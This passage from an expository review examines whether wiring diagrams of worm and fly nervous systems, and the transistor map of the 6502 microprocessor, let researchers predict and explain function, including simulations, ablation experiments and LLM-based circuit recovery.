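The atlas also predicted the spontaneous activity of other worms better than the wiring model did. But it records measured effects, so it shows that one neuron influences another without showing the route. It may also not apply fully to healthy, freely moving worms, because the genetically altered animals crawled at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second when free to move, compared with 0.15 for normal worms.

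### Groups in the wiring and groups in the signals

The wiring and the signals might share the same large-scale organisation even if individual connections do not match. In *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024) used the atlas to test this. Andrew Leifer at Princeton led both this study and the atlas. The team used a statistical method to group 188 head neurons by similar patterns of connection, first in the wiring and then separately in the measured signals.

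| | Wiring | Signals |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 20 | 6 |
| Size of groups | 1 to 20 neurons | 17 to 47 neurons |
| Odds that matching left and right neurons share a group | 38 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Overall flow from sensory to motor neurons | Yes | Not detectable |

The two groupings scored about 0.1 on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Forcing the method to find the same number of groups in both networks did not improve the agreement. The one clear match was the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, whose neurons have only two synaptic connections to the rest of the nervous system.

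Dvali and colleagues also compared the hubs, the neurons with the most connections. Only two, AVEL and AVER, which help the worm move backward, belonged to the core group of hubs in both networks. This result is less certain than the mismatch between groups, because neurons measured more often also tended to have more detected signals. Dvali and colleagues argue that this bias cannot fully account for the hubs they found. Wiring hubs do seem to matter for whole-brain activity, since *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* cites experiments in which inhibiting several of them disrupted the usual correlations between neurons.

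### A model restricted to the wiring

Another preprint from Leifer's group seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, Creamer and colleagues (2024) built a model in which one neuron can directly affect another only if the connectome contains a synapse between them. They fitted the strengths of these connections to recordings of neurons under stimulation, rather than trying to read them from the anatomy. They then stimulated neurons in the model and compared the results with measurements from worms they had not used for fitting.

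The model predicted these responses 92% as well as one set of measurements predicted another. It did so even for neurons with no direct connection to the stimulated cell. The model did much worse when Creamer and colleagues scrambled the wiring but kept the same number of connections. Adding connections that the connectome lacks did not improve it.

Both preprints can be right because a stimulated neuron affects others through chains of connections. In a simple linear model, let $W_{ij}$ be the strength of the direct connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$. The total effect of a brief pulse is then the sum over routes of every length:

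$$W + W^2 + W^3 + \dots$$

Here $W^2$ contains the effects of all two-step routes, $W^3$ those of all three-step routes, and so on. Suppose neuron A excites B with strength 0.8, and B excites C and D with strength 0.5 each. A also inhibits C directly with strength 0.4.

| Stimulate A and observe | Direct effect | Effect through B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.8 | – | 0.8 |
| C | −0.4 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0 |
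| D | None | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.4 |

An experimenter would find no overall response in C, which has a synapse from A, but a clear response in D, which has no synapse from A. A map of these signals would look quite different from the wiring, as Dvali and colleagues found. Yet the wiring and the right connection strengths are enough to calculate every response, as Creamer and colleagues found.

Scrambling the wiring makes a model perform worse because the real wiring rules out most possible connections. In the head, about 3,250 of some 35,000 possible connections exist, so a model that follows the connectome has to set about nine tenths of its connection strengths to zero. *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* reaches a similar conclusion from theory. Recordings from a small number of neurons let researchers predict the activity of the others well above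 chance, but only if they know the network's wiring.

The 92% figure measures the model against the limit set by how reproducible the responses are, and responses vary a great deal between worms and even between trials in the same worm. A model could come close to that limit and still predict a particular worm's response poorly. The variation could also hide signals that travel outside synapses, as Creamer acknowledged to The Transmitter.

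These signals are also the main source of unresolved tension between the model and the atlas. The model has only synapses, so if it reproduces RID's effect on ADL, it must do so through a chain of them. It would then predict that the effect persists in worms that cannot release neuropeptides, but Randi and colleagues found it reduced or absent in those worms. Leifer thinks most signalling follows the wiring, and Creamer adds that signals outside it may still be very important for particular pairs of neurons.

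### The proposal to measure every neuron

Haspel and colleagues, a group of more than 30 researchers, want to collect the data that earlier projects lacked. They propose to measure an input-output function for every neuron, which would give the neuron's activity from the activity of all the cells that influence it, whether or not they do so through synapses. They compare the plan to simulating a microprocessor from the behaviour of its transistors.

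Their plan depends on controlling neurons in large numbers of worms. They suggest breeding worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of responding to light, so that researchers can switch on about two neurons in a typical worm. Flashes of light would then test many different combinations across the worms. The combinations matter because the atlas stimulated neurons one at a time, and a neuron's response to two inputs together may not be predictable from its response to each alone.

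Haspel and colleagues estimate that they need about 900,000 seconds of recording, for example 1,000 seconds from each of 900 worms. They admit this figure is very uncertain, because nobody knows how complicated the neurons are. In a test on a simulated network of 100 neurons, recording for longer reduced the errors somewhat, but disturbing the network during recording reduced them far more.

Existing data will not be enough. In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, Boyden and Körding (2025), who both took part in the proposal, note that the wiring, gene expression and activity data came from different worms, which makes them hard to combine. They want to record a worm's neural activity and then map the wiring and molecules of the same animal. As a smaller step, *Homogenized C. elegans Neural Activity and Connectivity Data* (Simeon, Kashyap and colleagues, 2025) puts existing recordings and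 wiring maps into a common format.

Haspel and colleagues define success as a "digital twin" that responds to any stimulation as real worms do, and a thousand versions of it should vary as much as a thousand worms. They count the ability to simulate a worm as one kind of understanding, and expect it to help researchers reach other kinds.

Such a model might predict the worm's behaviour without explaining it. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who was not involved in either preprint, told The Transmitter that Creamer's model doesn't show researchers where the causality comes from. He suggested testing it on a part of the nervous system whose pathways researchers already understand fairly well, such as the sensory system. Reviewers of *The digital sphinx*, in which a worm's connectome drives a simulated fly's body, warn more generally against reading too much into a model with many adjustable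 parameters just because it fits data or reproduces simple behaviour.

Haspel and colleagues share part of this worry, and ask how often fitted models "get the correlations right and the causality wrong". Their plan to disturb every neuron addresses that part well. A model that correctly predicted the effects of new disturbances would pass the intervention test, and Creamer's model already does so to some extent for single neurons. But correct predictions would not show which of the model's thousands of numbers matter for a given behaviour, or why. To find out, researchers would have to experiment on the model, as Lenhard described for simulated lubricants. Unlike in a living worm, they could change any connection and repeat the experiment as often as they liked.

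A smaller model shows what such an explanation might look like. *A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) simulates a core group of neurons that control whether the worm crawls forward or backward, and that receive input from more than a hundred others. It takes its wiring from the connectome and its electrical properties from recordings. The simulated neurons switch between the two directions at seemingly random moments, much as in real worms. The researchers propose that gap junctions and chemical synapses play different roles in the switching. Experimenters could test that idea by blocking gap junctions between these neurons in living worms and observing how often they change direction.

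## The fruit fly: what simulations built on the full wiring diagram show

Worm researchers had a wiring diagram for decades before they could record from most of the animal's neurons. Fly researchers were in a better position. They already had years of recordings, and could switch chosen types of neuron on and off, when the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult female's brain in October 2024. It contains 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons through electron microscope images, and people then spent 33 person-years correcting the first version, according to Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*

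A map of a male fly's central nervous system followed in September 2026. Januszewski and Jain (2026) report in *A connectomics milestone* that it contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. It includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of the spinal cord, so researchers can trace signals from the brain towards the muscles. Both fly maps share many of the worm map's omissions.

### A ring that holds a direction

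An animal that keeps track of which way it is facing has to remember a direction and update it each time it turns. In the 1990s theorists who studied rats proposed a network that could do this. Its neurons can be pictured in a circle, each standing for one compass direction. Neighbours excite each other, and neurons further apart inhibit each other. Activity gathers into a single bump, because inhibition from the stronger of two bumps silences the weaker one. The neurons in the bump keep one another active, so the bump stays in place without outside input.

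To move the bump, the network needs two more sets of neurons. Each receives a copy of the bump and sends it back shifted by an angle $\delta$, one set clockwise and the other anticlockwise. In a simplified version, the bump has the shape $\cos(\theta - \varphi)$, where $\theta$ is a neuron's position on the ring and $\varphi$ is the centre of the bump. If the two sets have strengths $R$ and $L$, the ring receives

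$$R\cos(\theta-\varphi-\delta) + L\cos(\theta-\varphi+\delta)$$

The sum is another bump of the same shape, with its centre moved by an angle $\Delta$:

$$\tan\Delta = \frac{R-L}{R+L}\,\tan\delta$$

When the animal walks straight ahead, $R$ equals $L$ and the bump stays where it is. A turn makes one set more active than the other. With $\delta = 45°$, $R = 1.2$ and $L = 0.8$, the bump moves by about 11°.

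In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman recorded neural activity in flies walking on a ball and found such a bump, which moved around a ring-shaped structure in the middle of the brain as the fly turned, even in the dark. Two years later, Jayaraman's group used light to create a second bump, and the original one disappeared, as the theory predicts. Other recordings identified the neurons that shift the bump, and detailed wiring maps then showed their offset connections. The theorists' ring was an abstract arrangement, since the corresponding neurons in a rat do not sit in a circle, but the fly has a physical ring.

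Because the theory came first, experimenters knew to compare the bump's position with the fly's heading, to try forcing a second bump, and to look for shifted connections in the wiring. They would not have got these ideas from a table of synapse counts, and a circle of neurons could in principle track something other than direction. The theory also predicts what happens when the circuit is changed. If someone silences one of the shifting sets, $L$ is zero and the bump should drift steadily one way. Once the ring's purpose was established, Garner, Kind and colleagues could use the wiring to predict which features of a scene guide the fly (*Connectomic reconstruction predicts visual features used for navigation*, 2024).

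The wiring diagram sometimes suggests what a neuron does before anyone has recorded from it. The review *Connectomes* describes LT52, a group of visual neurons discovered through the wiring diagram. They receive input from sensors in the front legs through a path of only three synapses, and they connect to cells that make the fly steer towards moving objects. This suggested that LT52 stops a grooming fly from steering towards its own leg. Later recordings were consistent with this idea, as the neurons responded more reliably to signals about the fly's own movement than to visual objects. But researchers could make the inference only because they already knew what the neighbouring cells did.

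### A whole brain with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated about 127,000 neurons from a version of the female map and treated them all as identical. Each neuron has a voltage $v$, which follows

$$T\,\frac{dv}{dt} = g - (v - v_{\text{rest}})$$

Here $T$ is 20 milliseconds and $g$ is the input from other neurons. When a connected neuron fires, $g$ rises by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two if the connection is excitatory, or falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory, and then fades within a few milliseconds. A neuron rests at −52 millivolts, fires when it reaches −45 and then resets. With these values, about 160 excitatory synapses must be active at once to make a resting neuron fire.

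Most of the parameters came from earlier work, including a simulation of the direction ring. The model set each neuron to excite or inhibit others based on the chemical it releases, which software had predicted from the images. Shiu and colleagues adjusted only the 0.275 millivolt value, choosing it so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons would make MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube, fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. The strength of MN9's response to sugar was therefore fitted, and the model's predictions are about which other neurons carry the signal.

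To test them, the group used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched whether the part of the feeding tube that MN9 controls moved.

| | Tube moved | Tube did not move |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted none | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right for 95% of the 106 types, but predicting no movement every time would have been right for 87%, because only 14 types moved the tube. A fairer measure is how often the model was right when it predicted movement, which was for 10 of 11 types. Of all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% were correct, or 84% without this experiment.

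Some predictions went against expectations. In the model, a group of taste neurons named Ir94e, which biologists had thought attracted flies to mild salt, suppressed feeding unless the sugar signal was strong. Living flies behaved the same way. The model also did well on a circuit that makes the fly clean its antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same cell in this circuit, with 103 and 78 synapses. Only the first group strongly activated the cell in the model, and recordings confirmed this, although anyone reading the wiring map would expect both groups to activate it. In the simulation, the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit the cell. Silencing those three in the model let the second group's signal through, but nobody had yet tested this in a fly.

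All neurons in the model are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. The model therefore missed a cell type called Phantom, which probably triggers feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. It also missed Usnea, whose effect seems to depend on neuropeptides, the signals that also caused problems in the worm. The model's accuracy depends heavily on knowing which connections excite and which inhibit. When the group assumed that the common transmitter glutamate excites neurons instead of inhibiting them, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and false alarms in the light experiment rose from 1% to 16%.

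This is a partial success on the irrelevance test. Real neurons differ in shape and electrical behaviour, but most of those differences seem not to matter for a short reflex from taste to movement. Changing the fitted constant by 30% in either direction still left at least 85% of the predictions correct.

### Adding an assumption about the task

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) allowed neurons to differ but assumed they knew what the circuit was for. They modelled 64 types of neuron in the part of the visual system that detects motion, using older maps of small regions. The wiring pattern repeats across the eye, so they could extend it to 45,669 neurons with about 1.5 million connections. Neurons of the same type shared their properties, which left only 734 unknown numbers. The researchers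 set these by training the network to work out how things move in film clips, without using any recordings of neural activity.

They trained 50 such models from different starting points and compared them with 26 published studies, concentrating on the ten that did the task best. Some visual neurons respond more when the light gets brighter and others when it gets dimmer. Taken together, the ten models correctly predicted this preference for all 32 neuron types in which experimenters had measured it. The simulated T4 and T5 neurons also detected motion, as the real ones do, with each tuned to one of four directions.

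The models show how a T4 cell can detect upward motion. It receives fast excitation from the centre of its patch of the visual field and slower inhibition from just above. For example, a bright edge might take 50 milliseconds to travel between the two places, and the inhibition might take 50 milliseconds longer than the excitation to act. An edge moving up then excites the cell 100 milliseconds before the inhibition arrives, so the cell responds. If the edge moves down, excitation and inhibition arrive together and cancel. Experimenters had already found this mechanism. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* recounts that an earlier partial map had shown the lopsided inputs and started a decade of experiments on them.

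The wiring and the task together did not always lead to one answer. For the T4 cells that detect upward motion, the 50 models fell into three groups:

| Preferred direction in the model | Average error on the task |
|---|---|
| Up (correct) | 5.297 |
| Down | 5.316 |
| None | 5.357 |

The correct group did best, but it beat the models that had the direction backwards by less than half a per cent. In the backwards models, two types of neuron that feed T4 had swapped their preferences for light and dark. A single recording from T4 would rule those models out and settle how the two input types respond. The method is therefore most useful for getting more out of a few measurements.

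Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that sparse wiring makes such models more accurate, as the worm results also suggest. They tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, building a model of each network from only its wiring and task. The activity of individual neurons in the model and the original typically had a correlation of 0.85 when the network had 10% of the possible connections, but only 0.38 when it had 80%. Evidently, a model trained on a task can behave correctly even though its neurons' activity differs from the original's, unless the wiring rules out most of the alternatives.

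### Similar wiring, different responses

Most published simulations have reproduced simple functions that biologists already understood, as the neuroscientist John Tuthill points out in The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*. Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin at Stanford made new measurements to test how well wiring predicts neurons' responses. *Testing the power and limitations of predictive connectomics* (Currier, 2025) reports results for more than 90 types of visual neuron. Types that responded similarly tended to have similar connections, but types with similar connections did not reliably respond similarly.

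The wiring predicted which colours, orientations and directions of motion a neuron prefers, but not how large a patch of the visual field it responds to. Many models include the assumption that a neuron with wider branches responds to a wider area.

The measurements also count against an assumption in both kinds of simulation, that a neuron adds up its inputs after weighting each by its number of synapses. Under this assumption, one input with 50 synapses has as much influence as 50 inputs with one synapse each have together. Currier and Clandinin (2025), in *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function*, found in 43 cell types that strong inputs have a disproportionately large influence. Modellers could build this into their equations, which might improve the simulations considerably.

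*Linking structure and function* (2025) argues more confidently that fly maps already show that scientists can predict function from structure. The evidence supports this for preferred directions and feeding reflexes. For the rest, Clandinin's comparison of the simulations to a pointillist painting, reported by The Transmitter, seems about right, because the overall picture is recognisable but no single detail should be given much weight.

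### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its video showed a virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding beside a display of flickering neurons. Eon had connected the fly brain model that Shiu and colleagues had built to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of the fly's body, and added part of a visual system. Philip Shiu was by then Eon's head of engineering.

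Accounts differ on how Eon connected the brain model to the body. In the company's blog post, a few hand-picked neurons in the brain model select commands such as "turn left" or "groom", and ready-made controllers in the body carry them out. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error which outputs earn a reward. Either way, the video is weak evidence about the brain model. Given controllers that can already walk and groom, a three-line program could produce much the same scene by choosing to groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. Shiu told The Transmitter that it was fair to say the simulation was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

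Two weeks after the announcement, Bingni Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington replied with *The digital sphinx*, the model with a worm's brain and a fly's body. It works as follows:

1. Readings from 148 sensors in the simulated fly's body go to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, through connections chosen at random.
2. Activity spreads through the worm's 302 neurons. Nothing in this part of the model learns.
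3. An added neural network turns the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's six legs. Reinforcement learning trains this network to copy the movements of real flies.

The virtual fly walked realistically, with well-coordinated legs. A worm has no legs, and it has fewer neurons in total than a fly has motor neurons for its legs. Realistic walking therefore cannot be evidence that the wiring in the middle is correct. The body model had already walked and flown under the control of an ordinary trained network that contained no animal's wiring.

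### Would the wrong wiring do as well?

The sphinx is a reason to test any such simulation by replacing the real wiring with random or wrong wiring and checking whether the result gets worse. Creamer's worm model passed this test, as did some of the fly models.

| Model | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shiu and colleagues, feeding | Shuffled the connection weights | MN9 responded to sugar in 1 of 100 runs, instead of all 100 |
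| Lappalainen and colleagues, vision | Kept the wiring but set the unknown numbers at random | Light and dark preferences still accurate, motion directions poor |
| Lappalainen and colleagues, vision | Trained with only the connections between cell types, not single neurons | Poor predictions of activity |
| *The digital sphinx*, walking | Used a worm's wiring in a fly's body | Realistic walking |

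The feeding result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the group chose the model's one constant to make MN9 respond with the real wiring. A stricter test would readjust the constant for each shuffled brain, or shuffle the weights only among neurons of the same type. The visual models had better controls, which separate the effects of wiring and training and show that predicting the direction of motion requires both.

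Brunton's group asserted that a random network would have produced walking as well as the worm's did, but did not test this. One reviewer asked for this control. Others suggested that, because worms also move rhythmically, the trained network may have used a rhythm in the worm's circuits. The wiring would then have contributed something, though nothing specific to flies. Testing a randomly connected network would show whether the worm's wiring contributed.

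Another reviewer asked how the group could have discovered that the sphinx was meaningless if they had not known it from the start. They could not have discovered this by watching it walk. When a model is built on a fly's wiring, experimenters can test its predictions about particular neurons by silencing those neurons in living flies, as Shiu and colleagues did. They cannot test the sphinx this way because none of its neurons corresponds to one in a fly.

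The same question applies to the hobby projects that followed the release of the male map, in which fly brains appeared to play video games. One played the rhythm game Beat Saber, but its creator said it had learned a single track and could not play others. Mineault found that other projects trained a flexible network on top of the wiring, or changed the connection strengths by training, which made the fly's wiring irrelevant.

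### Connecting the nerve cord to the legs

More careful models replace the arbitrary links between brain and body with measured ones. At the Society for Neuroscience meeting in November 2026, Mason McGill, who had worked on the visual model, presented a simulation that joins a map of the nerve cord to a reconstructed body. The team connected each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and connected thousands of bristles and other sensors to their neurons, according to the Chinese news report *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (Xu, 2026).

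When the team prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, neurons that run from the brain to the nerve cord became active in a pattern similar to that in living flies. Activating these neurons while the virtual fly walked forward made it turn. These results are better evidence than a lifelike walk because they involve identifiable neurons and an intervention. Repeating the experiment with the nerve cord's connections scrambled would show how much of the match comes from the wiring.

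In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking* (2026), Pugliese, Chou and colleagues, including Brunton and Tuthill, looked for the source of the walking rhythm. Biologists had long known that nerve cords can produce rhythms without rhythmic input, but had not worked out the circuit responsible for walking in any animal. The group simulated the fly's nerve cord and activated, in turn, the neurons that carry commands down from the brain. Activating DNg100, which experimenters already knew could trigger walking, produced the strongest rhythm in the leg motor neurons.

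They then removed neurons from the simulation until they reached the smallest circuit that still produced a rhythm. It had three neurons between the command and the motor neurons, two excitatory and one inhibitory. The full simulation had already produced the rhythm, but only this pruning showed how few neurons were needed.

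## A microprocessor studied with the methods of neuroscience

Pugliese and colleagues pruned a simulated nerve cord down to three neurons, but they had no finished account of the fly's walking circuit to check the result against. For a computer chip, the laws, parameters and state are all available, and engineers can explain what each part is for. If a method of studying brains leads to understanding, it should recover some of that explanation from a chip.

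In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple I and the Atari game console. The Visual6502 team had already dissolved the casing of several chips in acid, photographed the circuits and mapped 3,510 transistors with all their connections. A simulator built from this map computes the voltage on every wire accurately enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as an animal and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

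### What the analyses returned

They began with the wiring, using a statistical method from their earlier paper, *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), to sort the transistors in one region into types by their connections. Some of the types made sense to an engineer. One contained transistors that hold a stored value, and another controlled when three of the chip's registers, its small internal memories, exchange data with the rest of the chip. But the chip has only one physical kind of transistor, and the sorting did not show how the processor carries out an instruction.

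Next they disabled the transistors one at a time by forcing each permanently on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The published counts total one more than the number of transistors.) A neuroscientist who found 186 neurons that each mattered for a single behaviour might conclude that they were specialised for it.

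The recordings of activity were just as suggestive. Some transistors switched on most often after the screen had shown a pixel of a particular brightness, much as some neurons respond most to a particular stimulus. But Jonas and Kording knew that the five transistors they showed as examples had no direct role in setting brightness. Most pairs of transistors were almost uncorrelated, yet a model that treated all the transistors as independent badly mispredicted how many would switch on together. Neuroscientists have found both results in neurons. Average activity in different areas of the chip also showed rhythms like those in brains, but these were by-products of the computation.

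They then used Granger causality, which tests whether one area's past activity improves predictions of a second area's activity that already use the second area's own past. The test correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. In Pitfall it failed to detect the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it indicated a link between two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently.

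Finally, Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all the transistors into six signals. One closely followed the chip's clock, and another showed when the chip switched between reading and writing memory. These findings are correct, but the researchers could identify the signals only by comparing them with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew.

### From transistors to addition

An engineer's explanation of how the chip adds two numbers shows what these results lack. A transistor in the 6502 is a switch that closes when the voltage on its control wire is high. Ken Shirriff's *The 6502 microprocessor chip* (2013) explains how a few transistors form a logic gate. If two switches sit one after the other between an output wire and ground, the output stays high unless both are closed. The two control wires are the gate's inputs. If we write 1 for high and 0 for low, the output is 0 only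 when both inputs are 1. This is a NAND gate, and its output for inputs $a$ and $b$ is written $\overline{ab}$.

Nine such gates can add three one-bit numbers: $a$, $b$ and a carry $c$ from the column to the right. (The 6502's own adder uses a different mix of gates.) The first four gates produce

$$p = \overline{ab}, \qquad x = \overline{\overline{ap}\;\overline{bp}}$$

Here $p$ is 0 when $a$ and $b$ are both 1, and $x$ is 1 when exactly one of them is. The other five combine $x$ with the carry to give the sum bit $s$ and the new carry $c'$:

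$$q = \overline{xc}, \qquad s = \overline{\overline{xq}\;\overline{cq}}, \qquad c' = \overline{pq}$$

Working through the eight possible inputs shows that only the number of 1s matters:

| Number of inputs equal to 1 | $c'$ | $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

Read as a two-digit binary number, the outputs count the 1s, so $a + b + c = 2c' + s$. Eight of these circuits in a row, each passing its carry to the next, add two whole bytes. To see why, number the columns from 0 to 7 and multiply the equation for column $i$ by its place value $2^i$. When the eight equations are added together, every carry between columns cancels, which leaves

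$$A + B + c_0 = 256\,c_8 + S$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two bytes, $S$ is the resulting byte, $c_0$ is the carry into the first column and $c_8$ the carry out of the last. A table of four rows has thus settled all 131,072 possible inputs. The argument also shows which details are irrelevant, since any gates that reproduce the table would do.

The essential idea is that each wire stands for a digit with a place value. None of the analyses could have found this, because they measured relationships between transistors' activity, not what the voltages represented. What the voltages represent also depends partly on the program, which is outside the chip. Adding 80 and 80 produces the pattern 10100000, which represents 160 in one program and −96 in another that uses the top digit to mark negative numbers. Shirriff's article is about the small circuit that signals to the second kind of program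 that the result is wrong.

### Why there is no Donkey Kong transistor

The adder also shows how a transistor can matter for only one game. Suppose the transistor that $q$ controls is forced on in the gate that computes $c' = \overline{pq}$ in the second column from the right. The gate then ignores $q$, so it loses the carry whenever a carry arrives and exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is 1. It still gives the right output for the other six of the eight input combinations. The damaged chip adds 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 correctly, but it gets 0 for 3 + 1.

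Suppose that adding 3 and 1 requires a particular transistor, and that only Donkey Kong does this addition before its first frame. Removing the transistor would then make only Donkey Kong fail, although the transistor does the same job in every game. A small change to the program could reverse the result. Jonas and Kording make the general point that the transistors implement simple functions, such as adders, and that the findings are unlikely to carry over to other games.

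The result also depends on how the experimenter disables the part. If the same transistor is stuck off instead of on, the gate can never pull its output to ground, so the second column always sends a carry and even 0 + 0 comes out as 4. That would probably stop all three games. Researchers who ablate part of a language model must similarly choose what to put in its place.

The effect of disturbing a transistor also depends on when it is disturbed. Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, disturbed single transistors in the same simulated chip and measured which others changed almost immediately. One transistor, which acts on the chip's clock wiring, affected many others at one moment but only a few or hardly any at two earlier moments. Another was wired to other transistors but had no effect on anything when they tested it.

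An ablation with no effect is therefore weak evidence that a part is useless. Many of the 1,565 apparently dispensable transistors may be needed for instructions that none of the games had used before its first frame. In animals, another part may also take over the lost function. Benster's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes an experiment in which destroying cells in an area thought to be important for swimming made young zebrafish swim more often.

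### Objections to the comparison

Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that when Jonas presented the work, some neuroscientists said they had thought of the same experiment years earlier, and others accused him of attacking a straw man.

One objection is that games are poor behaviours to study. Starting a game involves many kinds of computation, whereas neuroscientists try to design tasks that isolate one. The simulation was also too slow for anyone to play, so the chip only ran the opening seconds without input. Jonas and Kording largely accept this. They write that ablation would have been far more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation, but that experimenters can rarely isolate a function so cleanly in a brain. Their results therefore justify caution about ablation during complicated behaviour more than during well-designed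 tasks.

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski objected to comparing the chip with a brain, because brains evolved, contain a lot of redundancy and rewire themselves as they learn, while a small team designed the 6502 to exact specifications. Jonas and Kording reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, because it has one type of transistor, it behaves identically every time and researchers can run any experiment on it. They see little reason to expect methods that fail on the chip to do better on a brain.

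That reply is convincing for correlations and rhythms, but less so for ablation. Sejnowski pointed out that a chip can run any program, whereas in a brain "the software is the hardware". A neuron can be specific to one behaviour in a way that no transistor in a general-purpose processor is specific to one game. Chalfie's laser ablation experiments on worms identified the neurons for moving backward and forward, and Shiu and colleagues found fly neurons that extend the feeding tube.

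Benster argues that better experiments were available. A researcher could vary the voltages on one transistor until its behaviour was clear, then do the same with small groups of transistors to find the gates. Larger circuits such as adders would come next. This would work on the one-bit adder, where eight tests would fill in its truth table, but the researcher would need to know which wires are inputs and where the adder ends. Benster acknowledges that neuroscientists do not know what the brain's modules are, or whether it has a hierarchy like the chip's. Jonas and Kording similarly say they could have searched for adders if they had known processors contain them.

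### How people reverse-engineer chips

People do work out how unfamiliar chips function, often to look for hidden malicious circuits, and they start out knowing a lot about how engineers design chips. Shirriff said in a comment on Hackaday's *how 6502 overflow works* (2013) that he had studied existing schematics of the 6502 and that the Visual6502 team had labelled many of the transistors. A talk published by the hackers' association CCC describes what people then learned from the transistor map about the chip's undocumented "illegal" instructions.

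Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on reverse engineering. Many of the techniques rely on regularities that follow from how designers work:

- All the digits of a number usually go through the same operation, so the gates around them look alike and share control wires.
- A chain of carries is a sign of arithmetic.
- In an adder, the lowest digit of an input can affect every digit of the result, but the highest affects very few. This reveals the order of the wires.
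- Designers reuse standard circuits, so analysts can compare an unknown one with a library of known ones.

Neuroscientists have no comparable library. Their closest equivalent is probably the theory of the fly's direction ring, from which they knew what to look for before they had mapped its wiring.

Karadağ and colleagues found that most research covers the early steps of dividing up a circuit and naming its pieces. Full automation "remains elusive", partly because separate techniques make incompatible assumptions. Experts still interpret the result by hand, and *I see an IC* (2024) likewise describes analysts as relying strongly on their own experience.

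### Automatic recovery

Wang and Kording trained a neural network to recognise cause and effect in the 6502's activity. They gave it recordings from half the transistors, together with the results of disturbing each one, and tested it on the other half. It averaged 0.48 for Donkey Kong on a measure of precision where 1 is perfect, against 0.13 for both correlation and Granger causality, and did about as well on the two games left out of its training. This result shows that a chip's activity contains more causal information than the standard methods extract. However, the network needed thousands of known answers for training, and a list of which transistors affect which is still far from explaining how the chip adds numbers.

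Language models have recently come closer to recovering the engineer's account. Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026), in *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, start from a circuit's gates with all names removed. Their system, LOCA, works as follows:

1. A program groups the memory cells that seem to belong together, such as the digits of a counter, and collects all the gates that determine their next values.
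2. A language model rewrites each group as short, readable code.
3. A checker either proves that the code behaves exactly like the gates or returns a case where it does not, and the model tries again.
4. The same language model joins the pieces and simplifies them, with a new proof at each step.

A circuit counted as recovered if the code was provably equivalent to it and eliminated more than 60% of the basic logical operations. Across 21 pairings of a model with a circuit, LOCA succeeded at least once in 17, compared with 6 when the model received the whole circuit at once. The location of the cuts mattered more than the size of the pieces. Standard methods that divide a network by its pattern of connections never led to recovery in these tests, even when the pieces were similar in size. This is a reason for caution about grouping neurons by their connections alone.

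The models might have memorized published designs, so Efe and colleagues changed one design in four places. Given the whole circuit, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had recovered the original design in four of five attempts, but it failed on the altered version every time. LOCA, using a smaller model, recovered the altered version in all three attempts.

They also gave a model 42 provably equivalent descriptions of one circuit and asked it how the circuit would behave. It answered 44% of the questions correctly from descriptions close to the raw gates and more than 80% from compact ones. Every description contained the same complete information, so the difference came from the form.

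*RTLREX* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model propose what a circuit computes, test the proposal on chosen inputs and revise it until a checker proves it correct. The method recovered all 30 circuits from a 2022 contest. To find out how one circuit treated the sum of two inputs, the model tried sums of 511 and 512. These contributed 511 and −512 to the output, so the circuit was using the sum's top binary digit to mark negative numbers, as some 6502 programs do.

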